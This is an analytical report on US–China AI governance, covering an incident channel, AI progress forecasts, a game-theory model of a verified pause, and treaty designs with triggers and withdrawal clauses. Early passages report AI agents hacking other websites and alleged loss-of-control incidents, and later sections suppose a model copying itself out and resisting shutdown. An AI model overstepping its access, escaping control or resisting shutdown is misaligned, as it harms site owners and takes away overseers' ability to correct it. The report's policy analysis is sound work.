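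Trump and Xi may have another chance to discuss AI in Miami, where the United States is due to host the G20 summit of major economies on 14 and 15 December. Trump says Xi will attend, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). A wider agreement on AI there looks unlikely. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, reported in July that Washington had cut back the summit's agenda. Britain also plans to lead the G20 and wants to make global principles for advanced AI its main subject, but it would have to overcome Trump's objections.

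### Earlier cooperation or the summer's incidents

The intrusion at Hugging Face became public in July 2026, and OpenAI later acknowledged that its agents had also hacked into other websites, including an Australian government site. California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges 80 loss-of-control incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Any progress after July might be a response to these events, so it helps to separate it from earlier progress.

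| | November 2023 to June 2026 | July to early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Wider membership** | Ten institutes form a network; the UN sets up a panel | The United States and China agree to a dialogue |
| **Deeper access** | Institutes test models before release, some without safeguards | Britain loses and regains access; private evaluators gain more at OpenAI |
| **Stronger obligation** | None from joint testing or incident work | Target dates for voluntary controls at American companies |
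| **Movement on a core question** | A promise to develop thresholds, not kept | None |

The timing suggests the incidents mattered. Washington and Beijing had published no new agreement on AI for 22 months, then settled on an incident channel within about ten weeks of the Hugging Face intrusion becoming public. The channel also deals with the problem that had just caused widespread alarm. In a preview of the Shenzhen talks, The Straits Times says the OpenAI hacks brought out-of-control agents to the forefront.

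Earlier talks on AI had left little to build on. The American officials who went to Geneva had worked for Biden, while Trump's Treasury Secretary led the new talks. China had never belonged to the network of institutes, so its officials had gained no experience there. The dialogue that the two governments created in September has much the same purpose as the Geneva meeting, where they exchanged views about risks, so they were restarting an effort that had lapsed.

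However, the incidents may not have started the new talks. Both governments' September texts refer to the "next" exchange, which implies officials had already held at least one. Berkowitz reports that Bessent worked on the channel with Chinese officials the weekend before the summit, but there may have been earlier contacts. If the talks began before July, the incidents could only have made them more urgent.

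Another explanation is that relations improved in general. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that at the same September summit, the two countries agreed to speed up work on military crisis communication and to continue trade talks. Concern about rogue AI agents does not explain the agreement on trade. The Geneva meeting and the nuclear statement had also come out of meetings between leaders. Progress on AI may therefore depend more on whether the two presidents want something to announce than on how well their officials cooperated last time.

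The incidents have had a clearer effect within the United States. At the end of September six companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House, and OpenAI has since given four private evaluators access to its laboratories. Depending on the task, they may see source code, training data and unfinished models. This access is much deeper than in the joint exercises, and OpenAI itself linked it to the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) says that on 3 December the companies agreed to aim for an external auditor by the end of the year and a board committee meeting to review compliance by the end of January. These commitments are to the American government and give other countries no right to see the results.

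Earlier voluntary work still influenced how OpenAI responded. The company had worked with outside evaluators for years, so it could turn to organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, which already knew how to test its models. This supports Baker's view that voluntary initiatives influence what follows, even if a crisis determines the timing.

Greater alarm did not always lead to more cooperation. A government that comes to see AI as more dangerous may guard it more closely. Washington agreed to a channel with its main rival and, in the same month, asked American companies to withhold models from its closest testing partner. According to Business Standard, the administration wanted to be sure the models were secure before anyone shared them.

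Some scientists think the incidents justify much more than governments have done. In October about 400 of them, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to set standards for containing dangerous models and keep a register of serious security incidents (Report, *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, 2026). They argued that voluntary commitments were not enough. Days earlier, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, had said the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI.

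The American government may be moving towards compulsory incident reporting for its own AI companies. In October Trump's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. If that becomes an enforceable rule, the government will have the information that Paul Triolo says an international channel needs. The promise to Beijing might have contributed, but the incidents alone would have been reason enough to demand these reports.

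## Whether there is time, and how agreements can commit states to the next step

Rival states that went from technical cooperation to a binding limit mostly took between two and twenty years to do so. The ozone convention led to controls in two and a half years. In Europe, fifteen years passed between the first notices of military exercises and a treaty limiting armies there. Whether governments have that long with AI depends on when it becomes dangerous enough to need a limit, and forecasters differ on this by decades.

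### Fast and slow forecasts

Some independent forecasters cited by Scher and colleagues give median dates between 2028 and 2033 for AI that can automate AI research. Progress could then speed up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) reports forecasts from the AI Futures Project, a research group, for the time between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The medians range from 9 to 18 months. Almost none of the earlier sequences would fit into that period, so governments would have to complete most of the steps before it began. They might also get little warning once it had begun, because in the scenario Gan uses, the first half of the progress takes about 15 months and the second half about three.

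The same forecasts allow for a much slower transition, with a one-in-ten chance that it takes more than 3.6 years in the fastest version and more than 15.5 years in the slowest.

Many AI researchers have expected a longer wait. In the 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite on extinction risk, the combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. That would leave about twenty years, enough for nearly all the earlier sequences. But the survey predates much of the recent progress. Governments may also need a limit well before 2047, because a model that is worse than people at many tasks might still escape its developer's control or help someone make a pathogen.

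Delay also weakens any limit that governments eventually set. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds every year. If governments took as long to negotiate a cap as they took to negotiate the ozone controls, 10^24 operations would by then train a model that now needs about 16 times as many. After five years, the computing needed would have fallen by a factor of 243.

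The historical comparison is a poor guide to how fast governments could move, though, because most of the time in the earlier cases passed before negotiations began. The seismologists' group met for eighteen years before talks on the comprehensive test ban started, and the talks then took about two. After Chernobyl, governments adopted a convention on notification of nuclear accidents within five months. A disaster or a change of leader could shorten the wait for an AI treaty just as sharply, and an average of past cases would not predict when.

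A shock would speed up the engineering less. The drafters of the Chernobyl convention had guidelines ready, and their treaty needed no inspectors. Most of the methods Scher and Thiergart examined for verifying a limit on training still need years of research. Even the AI Futures Project, which forecasts some of the fastest AI progress, allows for a long preparation. In its proposal, Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause development in 2035 and restart in 2040.

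### Why a pause gets harder to keep

Governments could also run short of time after agreeing to a limit. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a pause between two countries, a leader and a follower whose AI is six months behind. Both have stopped trying to make their AI more capable, but either could restart in secret. They continue their safety research and keep adding chips, so each country's computing power doubles every six months.

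Gan first works out how long the follower would need to catch up with a leader that stands still. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means picking up methods that the leader has already developed. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so it slows as the gap narrows. In the simplest version, the follower's own research adds *a* each month, diffusion closes a share δ of the gap *G*, and the follower catches up after

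ln(1 + δG/a) / δ months.

If diffusion initially contributes four times as much as the follower's own research, catching up takes twice as long as the original lead, so a six-month lead would last about a year.

That is true only at the beginning of the pause. Two years in, the follower has sixteen times as much computing power. Gan assumes that this makes its own research four times as fast, so a secret programme would catch up in 5.7 months. The gap that each side can see has not changed, because neither has advanced.

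Each country then has to decide whether cheating is worth it. Gan gives both countries the same payoffs.

| Both pause | It advances alone, unanswered | Both race | It waits while the other advances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. The figures combine the value of surviving, the much larger value of controlling the most powerful AI, the costs of development, and the chance of catastrophe, which rises from 10 per cent if both pause to 40 per cent if both race.

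Monitoring changes the incentives because a country that catches its rival cheating in time can restart too, leaving both with the racing payoff of 1.0. If the chance of being caught in time is *p*, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2*p* on average. Keeping the agreement is worth 2.5, so a chance of about 32 per cent is enough. Monitoring can therefore deter cheating even if it would fail to catch a cheater in time about two times in three.

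Monitoring has to be more intensive when there is less time to catch a cheat. Each country pays for monitoring in advance and would rather race than pay more than the 1.5 (2.5 − 1.0) it gains from cooperation. The agreement can therefore work only while enough monitoring to deter both countries costs each of them no more than 1.5.

| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Gain from cooperation |
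|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 1.5 |

The cost overtakes the gain at month 18.9. If monitoring cost twice as much, the two countries would have to pay 1.72 from the first day, so they would never agree. At half the cost, the agreement works through month 31.8 and does not break down after that. The pause is due to end after 36 months, so a country that began cheating after month 31.8 would not have time to catch up before the leader restarted on schedule.

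A slow response to a breach also shortens the time the agreement can work. If the leader needed two months to restart after discovering a breach, the agreement would work only until month 10.9 at the original monitoring cost. If the follower promised to match the leader's safety research, and this was verified along with the pause, the agreement would work until month 25.5, because cooperation would be safer and worth more to both.

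### What the dates depend on

Gan says that there is no evidence for choosing the values placed on survival and control, and that the dates depend on the chosen inputs. The dates are best used to see which changes matter.

Whether the agreement can start depends heavily on how similar the rivals are. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, so the agreement could not start unless monitoring became cheaper. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, close to Gan's assumption. But the model also requires 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress to come from diffusion, a figure Gan obtained by fitting the model to a scenario rather than by measurement. If Chinese developers rely more on their own research than this, there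 is less time to respond.

Gan also assumes that a follower wins something decisive by overtaking the paused leader. In the same scenario, a leader that waited out the full 36 months would still reach the end of the transition first, because its research would be much faster once it restarted. If finishing first is what matters, the follower gains much less by cheating. The shrinking window is a serious danger only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example in a war.

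The model's monitoring cost includes money and staff but not the secrets that inspectors might learn. Governments may worry more about losing those secrets, which would bring the real situation closer to the version of the model in which no agreement starts.

A more dangerous race does not necessarily make the agreement stronger, either. When Gan uses the scenario's own estimate that a race carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, the leader would at first rather let the follower cheat than restart and race. The follower knows this, so monitoring does not deter it. The leader's threat to race becomes believable after about six months of safety research, and the agreement works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

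Even where the agreement can work, the two countries might still race, because each does best by racing if it expects the other to race.

The result depends most of all on computing power continuing to grow during the pause. If the two countries also stopped adding chips, neither the time needed to catch up nor the monitoring would change. Scher and colleagues considered a stricter treaty that would dismantle existing chips and the industry that makes them, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to leave chips in use under inspection so that people could keep using existing AI.

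Early technical cooperation would help in this model if it made monitoring cheaper or the response faster. Joint work on verifying how chips are used could lower the cost of monitoring. A working channel between the two governments might speed up the response by letting officials question a suspicious finding quickly.

### A treaty with a trigger

Governments could avoid a second negotiation by writing the next step into the first agreement. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty of this kind. Developers would be free to continue unless the computing power used to train a model exceeded a set threshold. Above that threshold, they would have to let public testers examine the model during development and let auditors check their security and risk management. If the testers found the risk unacceptable, the country concerned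 would have to make the developer pause. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and it would need both the United States and China.

AI safety institutes would set and revise the amount of computing, and decide whether a model was too dangerous. Scholefield and colleagues describe them as an international network with authority to pause development, but accept that, for security reasons, an institute may be able to examine only its own country's models in depth. The other institutes would then have to recognise its results, so China, for example, would have to trust an American institute's decision on whether to stop an American company.

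The standard of proof is also unclear. Scholefield and colleagues want testers to be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. But they also say that countries must pause a model when testers determine that it does pose such a risk, which puts the burden on the testers. Many real tests would not establish whether the risk is unacceptable. Britain's institute has said that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe, and researchers cannot anticipate every way a model might do harm.

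One remedy is for states to agree in advance on a result that would be hard to dispute. Scholefield and colleagues cite a suggestion by the researcher Luca Righetti, whose example is a randomised trial of whether a model helps non-experts make a biological weapon. Such a trial would be slow and cover only one danger, but two governments could agree beforehand on what result would count. An incident, such as a model copying itself to outside computers against its developer's instructions, could serve the same purpose if the treaty defined it precisely.

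The proposal has no clause on withdrawal. Under the general law of treaties, as Finke explains, a state usually may not leave an agreement without such a clause unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. Leaving would therefore be unlawful in many cases, but a government could still do it.

Scholefield and colleagues recognise that support for a treaty may come only after people have seen concrete harm. They therefore want governments to set up incident reporting now to raise awareness of the risk. In their plan, incident reporting contributes to a treaty by changing public opinion, but it does not automatically trigger the next step.

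### Stages without a trigger

Scher and colleagues set out six stages that lead to their proposed halt and continue after it. In the first, the United States and China issue a joint declaration, promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, start tracking chips and begin research on verification. In the second, they open secure channels between senior officials, notify each other of large training runs, and exchange confidential annual reports on their most important AI systems, including the locations of the data centres. They do not negotiate the halt until the third stage, when they also test ways to check how chips are used. The halt takes effect in the fourth. The last two stages are for solving the safety problems and then building superintelligence.

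The September 2026 channel belongs in the second stage, but the two countries have skipped most of the first. They have announced no promise about cyberattacks and no joint work on verification.

The plan doesn't oblige a government that completes one stage to start the next, so two governments could exchange yearly accounts indefinitely without beginning stage three. Scher and colleagues call the plan a hypothetical scenario and expect governments to move to the next stage as political will increases. It sets out what negotiators should prepare and in what order, which could save time after a shock.

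The slow start is also hard to reconcile with their reasons for acting soon. They warn that chips will spread, that governments may build secret data centres, and that developers may train a dangerous model before anyone realises it. This objection applies least to preparations a government can make alone, such as locating the chips in its own country.

Once the ban was in force, an executive council would govern it, with the United States and China as the first members. Technical staff could change definitions and thresholds unless the council vetoed the changes, while amendments would need the council's consensus. Either country could therefore block attempts to loosen or tighten the treaty. Members of the Montreal Protocol can tighten controls by vote over a minority's objections, but it is hard to imagine the United States or China accepting that for AI.

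### Limits first, conditions for ending them later

Finke would reverse the usual order by having states first cap the computing used to train AI, and settle later what must happen before they raise the cap. In the ozone convention, governments put off controls while they studied the problem. Finke would put controls in place during the study, because AI changes much faster than the ozone layer.

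The agreement would run for five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap, covering AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The conditions would need the member states' approval. If the states could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

The member states would therefore decide, not the organisation. Finke prefers this because some governments will be more worried about AI than others, and each would fear conditions that were too strict or too lax. But a government that wanted to escape the cap could reject every proposal and then refuse an extension. Finke suggests letting an agreed subset of members decide if unanimity looks unlikely.

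A fixed end date also lets companies prepare. They could stockpile chips and improve their methods in the fifth year, then start much larger training runs as soon as the cap expired. The end date would give lobbyists a deadline to work toward as well.

Conditions based on evidence are hard to write, even for a single danger. Finke describes an experiment in which well-paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model give harmful answers. None got past its defences on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to everyone, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have relaxed the cap too soon.

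Finke also considers whether a period without AI incidents should count as evidence that a cap can safely be raised. It would be weak evidence, because models trained under the cap might be safe even if larger ones would not be. Someone who wanted to keep the cap could also cause an incident deliberately. Shared incident reports would therefore be more useful as a warning against raising the cap than as proof that raising it is safe.

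### What would stop a state leaving

The two proposals with exit clauses differ sharply on how hard leaving should be.

| | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|
| **Duration** | Unlimited | 5 years, with a possible 2-year extension |
| **Notice of withdrawal** | 12 months | 4 months |
| **Permitted reason** | Extraordinary events that endanger the country's supreme interests | Extraordinary events |
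| **What happens to the chips** | The country surrenders or disables its large clusters | It keeps them |
| **Main cost of leaving** | Loss of AI infrastructure, and possible attack if it pursues superintelligence | Damage to its reputation |

Each notice period reflects what its proponents fear most. Finke worries that a country outside the agreement might acquire enough chips to overtake the members. Builders have completed a leading data centre in about four months, so members might be unable to respond in time if the notice period were longer. Scher and colleagues worry more about a member leaving in order to race, and want the notice period to allow time to remove its chips under supervision.

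The clause would be hard to enforce against a great power. A government that left because it thought its survival was at stake would have little reason to hand over its data centres first. The treaty would permit other states to respond with sabotage or military strikes as a last resort, but a strike on American or Chinese data centres could start a war between nuclear powers. North Korea had far less power to resist than the United States or China, yet it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

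Scher and colleagues mention technical alternatives. Washington and Beijing could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's chips, or use chips that stop working unless several countries regularly renew their licences. Either would immediately penalise a state for leaving the agreement, without a missile strike. But each government would have to accept that its rival could disable its AI infrastructure over an unrelated dispute, such as one about Taiwan.

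Finke points out that governments are more willing to join an agreement if they can leave when their view of the risks changes, and that a country with no lawful way out may cheat. But reputation alone may not keep members in a five-year pause. In Gan's model, deterring a cheat becomes too expensive at month 18.9, and making the pause longer does not delay that point. The model does not exactly fit Finke's cap, which would allow some progress, but the pressure to leave would probably grow in a similar way as members acquired more chips.

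### Starting with a few committed states

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in 1998 for letting the most willing states write the rules and admitting others later. A reluctant state that helps draft an agreement can weaken it, whereas one invited later has to accept the existing terms or stay out.

Suppose five countries want to cut a pollutant by 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 per cent respectively. If all five had to agree, they might settle on 10. If the two that want the deepest cuts started alone, they could agree on 40. The country that wants 30 might still join if membership gave it access to a valuable market, and each new member would make that market larger for the next country considering joining.

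This design has no trigger for a tester to judge. The members decide whom to admit, and an applicant shows its commitment by accepting the terms. Members stay because they would lose the benefits reserved for the group if they left. Scholefield and colleagues describe one way to create such a benefit for AI. An international organisation would certify countries that enforced its standards, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones.

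But a group of states keen on a limit but without leading AI companies would have little AI development to limit, and the US and Chinese governments are among the least willing to accept one.

Taiwan and the Netherlands have some leverage because their companies are essential to making advanced chips. A group that included both could in principle make chip sales conditional on joining. But that would put pressure on the United States as well as China, and Taiwan in particular relies on American protection. A more realistic use of the design is for willing countries to adopt binding rules on testing, inspection and incident reporting first. They would gain experience and a treaty text tested in practice, while the United States and China remained outside.

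### Whether a reluctant government would accept an automatic limit

Because governments disagree about the danger, a conditional promise can attract one that rejects an immediate limit. Suppose the US government thinks it would lose 100 units of value under a limit, but sees only a 5 per cent chance that the trigger will ever be met. Its expected loss from signing is 5 units, which it might accept in return for the same promise from China. A more worried government might sign because it expects the limit to apply.

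When the trigger is about to be met, Washington stands to lose close to 100, so it has a strong reason to dispute the finding, pressure its testers or leave the agreement.

The Treaty of Rome contained two automatic steps with the same legal force. The six members removed their tariffs ahead of schedule because their exporters wanted it, but the move to more majority voting in 1966 helped provoke de Gaulle's boycott. The outcomes differed because France still wanted the tariff cuts when they fell due but no longer accepted the voting change. Canada similarly left the Kyoto Protocol before its automatic penalty could apply.

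In the two-round model, a state can pretend to be trustworthy while little is at stake, and its more honest partner can protect itself only by refusing the larger second round. An automatic trigger would take away that protection by committing the partner to the second round in advance. Accepting this would be reckless unless inspectors were ready to verify the limit from its first day, so the treaty would need to require both evidence of danger and working verification before the limit applied.

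Neither Washington nor Beijing looks likely to agree to a broad trigger such as "unacceptable risk", since both oppose slowing AI development and either could be outvoted on the finding or embarrassed by it. They might accept a narrower one. Xi wants AI kept under human control, and Trump has spoken of moderate regulations for safety. The two governments could agree that if a model escaped its developer's control and resisted attempts to shut it down, both would pause training of similar models for a fixed period. They would have to define "similar" and let each other's experts examine the evidence.
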